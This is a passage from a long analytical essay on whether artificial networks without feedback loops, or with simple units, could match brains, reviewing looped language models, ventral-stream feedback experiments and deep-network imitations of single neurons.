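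*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) sets up the second kind of comparison for language models. Every model has a depth of 20 blocks and does about the same computation for each token. Four of the 20 blocks run once, and the other 16 are either all different or made up of a smaller group that repeats:

| Repetitions | Different blocks in the repeated part | Parameters, compared with no repetition |
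|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 61% |
| 4 | 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 2 | 31% |

The figures are slightly higher than the block counts alone would give because looped models have a small extra layer that supplies the input again at each repetition. The models with more repetitions need much less memory, but they cannot perform a different operation at every level.

*Parcae* (2026) compares models with the same number of parameters and the same total training computation. A looped model uses more computation per token, so it has to learn from fewer tokens. Even so, as training computation grew, the best results came from increasing repetitions and data together, following a regular trend, rather than increasing data alone. At a given size, some looping was therefore better than none. Adding repetitions after training also helped, but by smaller and smaller amounts. These results don't establish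 that a looped model beats a larger ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation.

### Whether design still matters at scale

The two Olmo models are the best evidence that design matters less once models have learned from a lot of data. One had layers suited to tracking variables and the other didn't, yet they failed in the same way. Altabaa and colleagues likewise found that large language models behave differently from small transformers trained on a single task, and concluded that a theory of what such models can do has to include their data and training.

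However much data it is trained on, a single fixed-depth pass cannot compute permanents of every size, and it almost certainly cannot follow the cups through lists of every length. *Parcae* found that the best number of repetitions increases with the training budget. If large budgets made recurrence irrelevant, we would expect that number to stay the same or fall.

For premise 5, whether a system has a loop is a separate question from what kind of loop it has. ARC Prize's tests came close to separating the two in one small model. Replacing the model's brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer lowered its score by about 5 points, while no longer feeding its answers back into it lowered the score considerably more. Language models also rely on a loop very unlike the brain's wiring, since it runs through written text. Current AI therefore gives some support to the claim that the exact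 form of the loops doesn't matter, but very little to the claim that a system could be as capable without any.

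## Why brains use feedback loops

A feedforward network could in principle give the same outputs as a brain for any fixed length of time, yet brains are full of loops. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) consider three explanations, using vision as their example. Brains may face different limits on space, time and energy than computers do. The loops may do minor jobs while a feedforward pathway does the main processing. Or a method that uses loops may be fundamentally better for vision, which is the explanation they favour.

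Most of the research concerns the ventral stream, a series of about half a dozen areas that the brain uses to recognise objects. Signals from the eye pass through V1, V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the pattern of activity depends largely on which object is in view. Other connections run backwards along this path or sideways within an area.

### Fitting the network into a skull

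Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept that any recurrent network can be unrolled into a feedforward network for a finite time. But they regard feedforward networks as a special case of recurrent ones, not the reverse, because a feedforward network is a recurrent network whose loop weights are all zero. This argument alone does little to settle which kind is the special case, because an unrolled recurrent network is also a deep feedforward network whose layers share their weights.

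Their stronger argument is that unrolling makes some recurrent networks far too large for an animal's brain. They call a network realistic if it fits in the animal's brain and needs no more layers or steps than the animal can accommodate. Other recurrent networks are still realistic after unrolling.

Activity takes about 10 milliseconds to spread from one visual area to the next (Liao and Poggio, 2016, *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*), so one second contains about 100 steps. A human brain takes up about 1.3 litres, so unrolling all of it over one second would take 100 copies, or about 130 litres. This is a crude estimate, since many parts might not need copying and a better-designed feedforward network could be smaller.

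The larger network wouldn't necessarily do more computation, because each copy would work for only one step. But an animal has to grow its brain cells and connections, find room for them, and supply them with energy even when they are idle. It also has to set the strengths of the connections, using either its limited experience or its genes. Learning might be easier with fewer strengths to set, though van Bergen and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that very large feedforward networks often do surprisingly well on new examples.

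### Five proposed benefits

Compact hardware is one of five proposed benefits of feedback loops. Another is flexible depth, since a recurrent network can stop early on an easy image and run longer on a hard one.

Loops also allow goals and expectations to influence vision. An animal looking for red berries does better if its visual areas give priority to red things. The goal is held elsewhere in the brain, so signals have to travel back to those areas. However, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that this may take only two sweeps, which are easy to unroll. The first would go backwards to prepare the visual areas, and the second would go forwards to interpret the image.

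A fourth benefit comes from the regularity of the world. Objects move according to the same laws at every moment, so a network can use one rule again and again to predict what comes next and correct the prediction. Engineers do this with a Kalman filter, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{estimate}=\text{prediction}+k\,(\text{measurement}-\text{prediction})$$

Suppose an object moves 2 units per step and its last estimated position was 10, so the prediction is 12. If a noisy measurement gives 13 and $k=0.25$, the new estimate is 12.25. Unrolling this rule over unlimited time would take infinitely many layers. But with $k$ fixed at 0.25, the filter has fading memory. Measurements at least 20 steps old contribute only about 0.3% of the estimate, so a limited window is enough in practice.

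Finally, a recurrent network can start with a rough guess and improve it repeatedly, even when the image stays still. Suppose a network has to trace a contour made of 20 short edges. If the contour can continue in three directions after each edge, there are $3^{19}$, or about 1.2 billion, possible contours from a given first edge. A network with a separate detector for each contour would be enormous, but a recurrent network needs few parts to repeatedly apply a rule about which neighbouring edges belong together. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite a network with sideways connections, built by Linsley and colleagues, that rivalled the best feedforward networks at tracing contours with far fewer parameters. However, repetition takes time, so it may be too slow when an animal is in danger.

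A deep feedforward network can shrink in this way only if it can usefully apply the same operation many times. A network that needs a different operation in each of its 100 layers gains nothing from a loop. The recurrent networks for the sawtooth and $x^2$ could be small because they met this condition. How much a brain saves by using loops therefore depends on how repetitive its computations are, which experiments would need to measure.

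### The case for a feedforward core

Many vision researchers have thought that the brain can do most of object recognition without feedback loops. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* notes that people and macaques can recognise objects from views shorter than 100 milliseconds. Thomas Serre and colleagues built a feedforward model that matched people at quickly judging whether a picture contains an animal, and *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) treats this result as support for the feedforward view. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* calls that view a "simple but powerful, first-order framework" but allows that it may be incomplete. In this view, the feedforward pass identifies the object, and feedback adjusts how strongly cells respond, for instance when an animal pays attention.

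People who defend the view that a forward sweep is enough for recognition usually limit the claim to what they call core recognition, which is fast recognition despite changes in an object's position, size or angle. *Beyond core object recognition* argues that recognizing partly hidden objects requires more than a forward sweep.

*Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* reports that feedback can affect the area immediately below in as little as 10 milliseconds. Short loops could therefore run several times before IT has finished responding. This weakens the argument that object recognition is too fast to involve feedback, though the paper accepts that researchers can read an object's identity from the first IT responses, which suggests a largely feedforward process.

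*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (Xie, Singer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback only changes the strength of responses. The researchers used backward masking, in which a second pattern shown soon after the target image disrupts feedback about the target but leaves the first forward sweep mostly intact. The mask appeared either 17 or 600 milliseconds after each of 24 images. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 31 people and separately scanned the brains of 27, then trained classifiers to identify the image from brain activity.

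From about 120 milliseconds after the image appeared, classifiers trained on recordings made with one mask delay did much worse on recordings made with the other. This suggests that feedback did more than scale all the responses up or down together, since the classifiers should have transferred well if it had done only that. In a higher visual area, undisturbed feedback also changed the activity from a pattern typical of moderately complex features to one typical of more complex features. Activity caused by the early mask itself may explain some of the poor transfer, though the researchers paired masks with images at random to limit this.

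People in the scalp-recording experiment still chose the right answer about 79% of the time with the early mask, compared with 88% with the late one and 50% for guessing. Much of recognition therefore seems to work with far less feedback, as the feedforward view predicts, even though feedback does more than turn responses up or down.

### Network comparisons from 2016 to 2020

Liao and Poggio started from residual networks, very deep feedforward networks that had recently set records in image recognition. Each layer computes a change and adds it to what it received:

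$$h_t=h_{t-1}+K(h_{t-1})$$

Normally every layer has its own version of $K$, but if all the layers use the same one, the formula describes a recurrent network. Liao and Poggio trained both kinds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour images 32 pixels wide. Sharing weights reduced accuracy only slightly. A recurrent network with two groups of units did better than residual networks that had separate weights and more parameters. It also improved as its running time increased from 2 steps to 10.

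Liao and Poggio conjectured that deep feedforward networks work well because they imitate shallow recurrent ones. The result suggests that recognising small images involves many repeatable steps. Their model fits fast recognition less well, since they estimate that each step corresponds to 20 to 50 milliseconds in a brain. Ten steps would take 200 to 500 milliseconds, while the inferior temporal cortex carries useful information after about 100 milliseconds.

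Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, used ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories. All their networks were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small filters at every position in an image. For a fair comparison, the researchers enlarged the feedforward networks in several ways to give them at least as many parameters as the recurrent one.

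| Network | Correct on ImageNet | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Basic feedforward | 58.4% | 11.0 million |
| Feedforward, larger filters | 56.5% | 39.8 million |
| Feedforward, more filters | 60.3% | 40.0 million |
| Feedforward, more layers | 62.7% | 28.9 million |
| Recurrent | 64.4% | 28.9 million |

They also unrolled the recurrent network and trained each copy with its own weights. The resulting feedforward network had 212.7 million parameters and was more accurate than the recurrent one, so the loop's advantage holds only for networks with a similar number of parameters.

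The recurrent network could also trade accuracy for speed. At each step it gives a probability for every category, and it stops when the entropy of these probabilities, $-\sum p\log p$, falls below a threshold. Entropy is lower when the probabilities are more concentrated. For two categories, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. A lower threshold makes the network run longer and raises its accuracy. With the threshold set so that the average amount of computation matched that of a feedforward network, the two were about equally accurate. The loop thus reduced the number of parameters but not the average computation, though it let the network use less computation on easy images and more on hard ones.

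People also take longer over some images than others. Spoerer and colleagues timed 20 people as they sorted 96 pictures into animate and inanimate things. A recurrent network trained on more natural categories predicted their reaction times better than any of the feedforward networks, including the unrolled one. Its advantage over the unrolled network must come from training, because the unrolled network could have had exactly the same weights. No network predicted a person's times as well as other people's times did.

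Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's evidence includes a 2019 experiment in which Kar and colleagues searched for images that primates recognise but a feedforward network doesn't. They tested two monkeys and 88 people on 1,320 images, each shown for a tenth of a second, and compared the results with AlexNet, a feedforward network with eight layers. The monkeys did far better than AlexNet on 266 of the images and about equally well on 149 others.

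About 115 milliseconds after an easier image appeared, recordings from 424 sites in IT could be used to identify the object as accurately as the monkeys did. For the harder images, this took about 145 milliseconds. Cells began responding equally soon to both sets, so the extra 30 milliseconds were probably needed for further processing. AlexNet predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the early IT responses, but less than 20% in the later ones.

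Deeper feedforward networks partly closed this gap. They failed on fewer images and predicted the late responses better, as did a shallower network with loops. Extra layers and loops seem to serve a similar function here, as we would expect from the theory of unrolling. IT took even longer on the images that the deeper networks still got wrong.

Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, compared feedforward and recurrent networks with human brain activity over time. They measured the magnetic fields from the brains of 15 people looking at 92 images. For each brain region and moment, they calculated how much the responses to each pair of images differed. They then trained the networks to reproduce these differences on other images and tested them on the original 92. The feedforward networks had as many parameters as the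 recurrent ones, and their units could build up activity gradually, so their response to an image could also change over time.

The table gives the correlation between network and brain for the average difference between images as it changed over time.

| Brain region | Recurrent | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Intermediate areas | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| High-level areas, including IT | 0.97 | 0.47 |

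The recurrent networks also matched the detailed pattern of differences better. In the brain recordings, the distinction between animate and inanimate things peaked at about 160 milliseconds in the high-level areas and about 260 milliseconds in the intermediate areas. A single forward sweep would produce the opposite order. But "required" in the title is too strong if it means that no feedforward network could fit the data. Kietzmann and colleagues compared networks with the same number of layers, and an unrolled copy of their recurrent network, read out at the right layers, would fit exactly as well.

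### Newer tests

By 2025, behavioural evidence looked much less favourable to recurrent networks. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) compared 15 networks with 218 people on images of eight kinds of object. They made the images harder in 16 ways, such as covering parts of the object or adding a cluttered background. In half of the human trials, a mask followed the image. The mask made people less accurate on the harder versions but had no significant effect on the easier ones, which suggests that people relied on feedback for the hard images.

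Larger networks recognized those images more accurately, and after allowing for size, recurrence made no significant difference. The most accurate was VGG16, a feedforward network with 110 million parameters, which was about 10% more accurate than the others on average. The kinds of change that made recognition hard for it were also the closest match to those that made it hard for people. Larger recurrent networks made mistakes less like people's than smaller ones did, while the mistakes of two large feedforward networks matched people's about as closely as the reliability of the human data allowed.

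Deeper and larger feedforward networks have therefore closed the gap in accuracy on these tasks, and they do better on mistakes. But Maniquet and colleagues measured size in parameters, and they note that recurrence would improve accuracy without adding size if size were measured in units. The number of units is probably more relevant to a brain, which has to fit inside a skull. They also took each recurrent network's answer at a single time step, so the experiment didn't repeat the test of reaction times. All 15 networks came from older families of designs, and today's largest vision models might behave differently.

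Recordings of brain activity still point towards loops. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) recorded simultaneously from V4 and IT in two macaques that viewed 1,000 images from 100 categories. A single forward sweep should produce one period when V4 activity predicts later IT activity, but they found two. In the first, V4 activity at 46 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 74, mostly for simple features. In the second, V4 activity at around 80 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 120, with more information about categories.

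They also tried to identify an image's category from the IT recordings. A standard linear method that averaged the activity over 100 milliseconds was right 24.6% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. A small recurrent network was right 42.5% of the time when it received 20 successive recordings, but only 25.4% when it received the average instead. The changes over time evidently carry a lot of information about the category. This doesn't show that loops produce that information or that the rest of the brain uses it. A feedforward network that received all 20 recordings at once could in principle use it too. Anthes and colleagues think loops are the likely cause, but they describe their evidence on the flow from V4 to IT as correlational.

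Two other recent comparisons agree with theirs. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* models the visual pathway that handles motion, and a version of the model without loops matched the brain less well. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) estimates how much a system's next state depends on its own activity, beyond what outside input explains. This share was larger than the share due to input in recordings from rats and monkeys making decisions, but smaller in five language models. A feedforward chain of stages can give a similar result to a loop on this measure, so the comparison alone doesn't show that loops are responsible. In a separate test, a second measure distinguished artificial networks with loops from those without, even when they were equally accurate.

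### Efficiency or necessity

The experiments support the claims that primate brains use loops to recognise objects, at least when an image is difficult, and that loops let a network do more with a limited number of connections. Neither claim implies that recognition requires loops, and van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept that a feedforward network might do as well or better on every task they cite.

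Feedback loops may save only a modest amount of space during a brief glance. At 10 milliseconds per step, the first 150 milliseconds allow about 15 steps, so unrolling the loops would take at most 15 copies of the areas involved, plus connections between them. These experiments don't show how small the best feedforward replacement for the ventral stream could be. The saving grows with time, and an animal's survival depends on much more than single glances. Premise 5 is therefore plausible if it means only that a loop-free network could give the same answers over a limited period, but much less plausible if it means that an animal could do without loops in a brain of the same size.

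Even an animal with a completely feedforward brain would be part of a feedback loop that runs through its surroundings, because what its eyes see next depends on where its brain has just pointed them.

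## Whether complex biological neurons put brains out of reach of artificial networks

Premise 5 also includes the claim that a brain's intelligence doesn't depend on the complexity of its neurons. People who reject this argue that a biological neuron does far more than an artificial one, so networks of artificial neurons are poor candidates for intelligence. The usual reply is that a network of simple units can approximate any continuous function, including whatever a single biological neuron computes. But this doesn't establish how many units it takes to imitate one neuron, so both sides could be right.

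### What a neuron does with its inputs

A neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. An artificial unit adds up all its inputs at once, but the effect of an input to a dendrite depends on where it arrives and what else is active nearby. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that a network needs at least one hidden layer to predict the output of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cell in the cortex. The hidden units correspond to the cell's dendrites, and the output unit to its cell body.

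Some human dendrites can compute something like exclusive or, which no single threshold unit can do. Their electrical pulse is largest when the input just reaches a threshold, and smaller when the input is stronger. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a dendrite that responds to either of two inputs alone but not to both together.

In August 2026, Scientific American reported on recordings from living animals in which dendrites seemed to process information independently of the cell body and preserve traces of past activity. Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, commented that "a neuron itself is already a neural network".

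The universal approximation theorem still applies to neurons this complex. Suppose a cell either fires or doesn't fire in each millisecond, and that this depends only on the last 153 milliseconds of activity at 1,278 synapses. Whether it fires is then a function of 195,534 binary inputs, and some three-layer network computes that function correctly for every combination of inputs. If we replaced every cell in a brain with such a network and kept the connections between cells, we would get a large artificial network that behaves like the brain, at least for a limited time.

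The theorem doesn't guarantee that these replacement networks are small. Hornik and colleagues showed that $n$ hidden units are enough for $n$ different inputs, but here the number of possible inputs has 58,862 digits. Finding out how large the replacement for one cell has to be requires an experiment.

### An artificial network for one cell

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained networks to reproduce a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the cell into many small compartments and solves thousands of equations for their voltages. The researchers sent random signals to the simulated cell's synapses for more than 200 hours of simulated time. Each network had to predict from the same signals whether the cell would fire in each millisecond and what the voltage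 in its cell body would be.

They measured how well the network predicted firing by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fires than to one in which it doesn't. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. They counted 0.9910 or more as a good fit.

The researchers started with a much simpler simulated neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit could imitate it. The layer 5 cell was far harder to imitate, and ordinary feedforward networks failed at every width and depth tried. The researchers then turned to temporal convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every moment.

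| Simulated neuron | Network that imitated it | Input history | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neuron with a leak and a threshold | One hidden unit | 80 ms | 0.9973 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 43 ms | 0.9913 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | Seven convolutional layers of 128 units | 153 ms | 0.9911 |

NMDA receptors are molecules at the synapses that let through more current when the voltage around them is already high, so an input has more effect if its neighbours are active too. Their current also lasts longer. In the simulation it faded over about 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 for the current through AMPA receptors, a faster kind. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors, they kept the AMPA receptors and raised the rate of the inputs so that the cell still fired as often as before.

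The researchers trained 137 networks of different widths, depths and input histories to find the smallest one that could imitate the cell. When the cell had NMDA receptors, the networks that imitated it well had between five and eight layers. The receptors mattered most in combination with the cell's shape, since the cell became easier to imitate when the researchers confined its synapses to part of the dendritic tree. A network with only four hidden units reproduced the response to nine NMDA synapses on one branch of another simulated cell. One of these units responded most strongly when the inputs arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

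The seven-layer network has 896 units, and Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* gives about 1,000 as the typical number for one cell. This count includes each filter once, although the network applies it every millisecond. The article adds that a single very wide layer might also work, but would probably need much more data and time to train. Some three-layer network can certainly imitate the cell, but the researchers didn't find one when they tried ordinary feedforward networks. Being able to represent a function therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it.

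### What the size of the network measures

The 2020 preprint of *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* calls the size of the network an upper bound on the cell's complexity, because training might have missed a smaller one. The researchers had tried only fully connected and convolutional networks. The required depth also depends on the threshold of 0.9910, which the seven-layer network only just passed. They report, however, that the effect of NMDA receptors doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

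An AUC of 0.991 is also less impressive than it sounds, because spikes are rare. The simple neuron fired about twice a second, and at the setting the researchers chose, its network gave about two false alarms a second, or one in 0.2% of the milliseconds without a spike. Many of these false alarms were probably within a few milliseconds of a real spike.

A commenter on an online forum, who linked to a thread by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, pointed out that nobody had tested how many biological neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. That number might also be large. It takes many step functions to approximate a sine wave closely and many sine waves to approximate a step function, but that doesn't make either one more complex. The commenter thought that allowing for this could easily reduce the estimate of 1,000 units by a factor of ten.

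*What can a neuron compute* (2026) comes closer to a reverse test. It uses an artificial network that imitates a layer 5 cell to calculate how the cell's synapses should change, then makes those changes in the detailed simulation. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, had already tried this method on exclusive or. In the 2026 work, a single simulated cell learned to classify images and sounds and to compute the parity of ten bits. A three-layer network can compute that parity with ten hidden ReLU units, so one cell can evidently replace a small network. The result doesn't show that one cell could replace 1,000 units, or how many cells would be needed to imitate an artificial network chosen in advance.

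The forum commenter also objected that the number of units needed per cell might change with the number of cells. Suppose it took $999+n$ units to imitate $n$ cells. One cell would then take 1,000 units, but a million cells would take only about 1.001 units each. The number per cell might fall like this if many cells do similar work, because the network would need to reproduce only their combined effect. It might also rise, because errors in one imitated cell would spread to the others. The experiment used only one cell, so it can't show whether the number per cell would rise or fall.

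Another commenter in the same discussion bet that much of a neuron's complexity isn't useful. A transistor's on-off behaviour in a computer chip is simple, but even a first approximation of its actual physics takes three equations with 22 parameters. A network that imitated every detail of the transistor would be reproducing mostly irrelevant physics. The analogy shows that complexity can be useless, but leaves open whether this is true of neurons. In *What can a neuron compute*, removing the NMDA mechanisms or simplifying the shape of the dendrites made the cell markedly worse at its tasks, so some of the complexity can be useful.

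All these results concern simulations. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay cautioned in Quanta Magazine that the 2021 study compares one model with another. Nobody can yet record all the inputs and outputs of a real neuron, which may be more complicated than the simulation.

### Human and rat neurons

In July 2026 some of the same researchers compared human neurons with those of other mammals. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the web page for their trained networks, explain the index they used. They trained a convolutional network of fixed size, three layers deep, to imitate each of 24 simulated neurons, and converted its AUC into a score:

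$$\text{FCI}=\frac{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big)}{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-0.9)\big)}$$

A cell's score rises as the network imitates it less well, from 0 at an AUC of 0.999 to 0.5 at 0.99 and 1 at 0.9. Steigman (2026) reports in a university press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence...*, that human neurons can perform significantly more complex computations than those of other mammals. Nautilus' *We may owe our intelligence to our unique neurons* quotes Segev calling a human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device".

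The index still depends on which network is used to imitate the cells. A different design might imitate the same cells more easily, and might even rank them differently. The headlines also overstate the measurements, which don't test whether the extra complexity makes anyone more intelligent.

### Smaller imitations

Changing the design does make a large difference. Ma, Li and Zhou (2023), in *Mapping Biological Neuron Dynamics into an Interpretable Two-layer Artificial Neural Network*, used units that can multiply. If $v_i(t)$ is the effect of synapse $i$ on its own, the voltage in the cell body is

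$$v(t)=v_0+\sum_i v_i(t)+\sum_{k<j}a_{jk}\,v_j(t)\,v_k(t)$$

where the numbers $a_{jk}$ describe how pairs of synapses interact. If two inputs would raise the voltage by 2 and 3 millivolts separately and their $a$ is 0.1, together they raise it by 5.6. For a simulated cell from layers 2 and 3 with NMDA receptors, the formula explained 93% of the variation in voltage. To predict spikes, the researchers added a drop in voltage after each spike. About 82% of the predicted spikes then fell within 10 milliseconds of a real one, and the model found 78% of the real ones. It has on the order of 100,000 parameters, compared with 10 million for the seven-layer network. Its test was less strict about timing, but the result suggests that the seven layers were partly a consequence of using units that cannot multiply.

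Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found an even smaller model by adding a loop. Their model neuron, called ELM for short, keeps a list of memory values $m$ that fade at different rates. Leaving out some details, each value follows the rule

$$m_t=\lambda\,m_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,g(s_t,m_{t-1})$$

where $s_t$ is the recent input at the synapses, $\lambda$ sets how slowly the value fades, and $g$ is a three-layer network. For a memory with a timescale of 25 milliseconds, $\lambda$ is about 0.96 per millisecond, so 37% of a trace remains after 25 milliseconds and 2% after 100. The ELM neuron is therefore a small recurrent network of the kind in the proofs for dynamical systems, with a three-layer network inside the loop.

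Spieler and colleagues tested it on the data from the layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors:

| Model | Parameters needed for a good fit |
|---|---|
| Convolutional feedforward network | About 10,000,000 |
| LSTM | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,000 |

The LSTM is a general-purpose recurrent network with no special resemblance to a neuron, yet it needed about a fortieth as many parameters as the feedforward network. Much of the reduction therefore seems to come from recurrence. The version with branches first adds up neighbouring inputs, as a stretch of dendrite does, and works only if it has correct information about which synapses are neighbours. The smallest successful version with branches had 5,329 parameters, including 2,925 weights on the inputs to its 45 branches.

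A single artificial unit is still not enough to imitate a biological neuron. That smallest form has 15 memory units and a hidden layer, and accuracy fell when the researchers used fewer than about 10 memory units or removed the hidden layer. But a few dozen units are enough when the network has a loop, compared with 1,000 when it doesn't. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* also uses an LSTM, combined with convolutional layers, to imitate detailed neuron models, including the way NMDA receptors boost inputs that arrive close together.

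These results support premise 5, because they greatly reduce the resources needed to replace a complex cell with simple units. They don't support the claim that loops are unnecessary, since the replacements that need the fewest resources have loops inside each cell.

### More neurons or more complex ones

Even if simple units can replace complex neurons, a designer with limited resources might do better with complex ones. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested this by building recurrent networks out of ELM neurons. They divided a fixed number of parameters $P$ among $N$ neurons, each with $k_e$ parameters for its internal workings and $k_c$ for its connections, so that $P=N(k_e+k_c)$.

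One task was to add two spoken digits, and another was to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. Adding neurons improved performance, and so did making each neuron more complex. When the total budget was fixed, the best networks had an intermediate number of neurons of intermediate complexity. Larger budgets favoured both more neurons and more complex ones. On the Wikipedia task, the best design in one comparison had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each, and with four times the budget it had 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

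Their explanation treats each neuron as a noisy channel. A more complex neuron carries a clearer signal, but the budget then pays for fewer of them. The useful information in the whole layer, in bits, is

$$I=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\!\big(1+s(k_e)\,i^{-\beta}\big)$$

where $s$ is the strength of a neuron's signal relative to its noise, and $\beta$ measures how much the neurons repeat one another. Suppose that they don't repeat one another at all ($\beta=0$), that $s=k_e/10$, that connections take 10 parameters per neuron, and that the budget is 1,200 parameters:

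| Internal parameters per neuron | Neurons | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 40 | 31.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 30.0 |
| 110 | 10 | 17.9 |

If the neurons are very simple, too many of the limited resources go to connections that carry mostly noise. Making the neurons very complex adds little information, because doubling a signal that is already clear adds only about half a bit. The more the neurons repeat one another, the less each extra neuron adds, so the best design then has fewer, more complex neurons.

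A neuron's complexity can also partly make up for poor wiring. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) compared networks in which each ELM neuron received inputs from one region of the senses, such as a narrow band of sound frequencies, with networks in which each neuron received the same number of inputs chosen at random. The networks with organised wiring recognised spoken digits and hand gestures more accurately. With more memory units in each neuron, this advantage disappeared for the digits and shrank for the gestures.

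These experiments count against the assumption that very simple units are the best choice. According to Quanta Magazine, Segev wants AI designers to replace each simple unit with a small deep network, while the neuroscientist Anthony Zador considers it an open question whether that would help. The 2026 results somewhat support Segev, but they all come from one family of model neurons. Spieler and colleagues also note that networks with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in running time and memory use. The best balance for a brain could be quite different, because a brain also has limited energy.

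### Cannell on general learning

Another defence of premise 5 is that how a brain learns matters more than its parts. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) argues that evolution supplies a general learning method, a rough initial layout, a system of rewards and a few simple circuits, and that a person learns nearly everything else. Cannell concludes that "the data is what matters".

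The main evidence is that parts of the cortex can take over one another's work. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed responses typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people who navigate by echoes process the echoes partly in areas that normally handle vision. Cannell also cites the success of deep learning, in which simple general methods work on many kinds of data.

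A commenter objected that specialised brain regions lie in much the same places in different people, and that damage to one can cause a very specific disability, such as being unable to recognise faces. The commenter added that people learn from far fewer examples than deep networks, which suggests stronger built-in biases. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also destroys any learned software running on it, and that the rewiring experiments rule out complex innate circuits for specific tasks, at least in the cortex.

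Cannell's argument relies very little on the equivalence of feedforward and recurrent networks. Cannell assumes that a general computer can compute anything computable, then makes a further claim about learning that no universal approximation theorem supports. Cannell accepts that learning is computationally hard and that a practical learner needs good built-in biases, and the complexity of neurons could be one of those biases. The ferret experiment can't rule this out, because visual and auditory cortex are made of similar cells. It supports the idea that one kind of cortex can learn many tasks, but it isn't evidence that a network of much simpler units would learn them equally well.

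The type of neuron matters more for Cannell's forecast that human-level AI might arrive around when artificial networks match the brain in computing power, measured roughly by numbers of neurons and synapses. That comparison depends on how many artificial units it takes to match one biological neuron, and estimates range from a few dozen to about 1,000.

### An argument that the mind is not the brain

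Holloway (2022), in Mind Matters' *Artificial neural networks can show that the mind isn’t the brain*, uses artificial networks to reach a very different conclusion. The argument goes like this:

1. A biological neuron is essentially a threshold unit, so error backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a network, cannot train it. If neurons are more complex than that, training them is harder still.
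2. Artificial networks are therefore better learners than brains, and whatever they cannot do, a brain cannot do either.
3. People can do things that artificial networks cannot.
4. So the human mind does things that the brain cannot, and the mind is not the brain.

The argument's first step misdescribes the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes a neuron's voltage with smooth differential equations, not with a threshold that jumps from 0 to 1. Even if backpropagation didn't work in a brain, other methods might, just as solving equations finds a hidden parity that gradient descent misses.

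Complexity doesn't make a neuron untrainable either, since *What can a neuron compute* reports training a detailed simulated cell on several tasks. Holloway assumes that a neuron equivalent to a multilayer network must correct errors in all its layers. The 2020 preprint suggests that only the first layer, which corresponds to the synapses, changes with learning, while the cell's shape and chemistry fix the others. *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) proposes that something like backpropagation might happen inside each neuron, perhaps through pulses that travel back into its dendrites. Neither proposal is established, but Holloway's argument holds only if both are wrong.

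The second step comes close to the universality argument. If "artificial networks" means every possible network, some network can match a brain's outputs over a limited time, so a task that no network could do would be beyond the brain too. But the third step is about networks that people had built and trained by 2022. A network that nobody has found may still exist, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Holloway's claim that networks could compete with people only in very narrow fields is also out of date, now that AI systems find proofs of research-level theorems.

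Universality can't show whether the mind is something more than the brain. If a person's responses over a limited period are a function of what the person senses, some artificial network can approximate those responses, whether they come from the brain alone or from something else as well.

### The cost of replacing every cell

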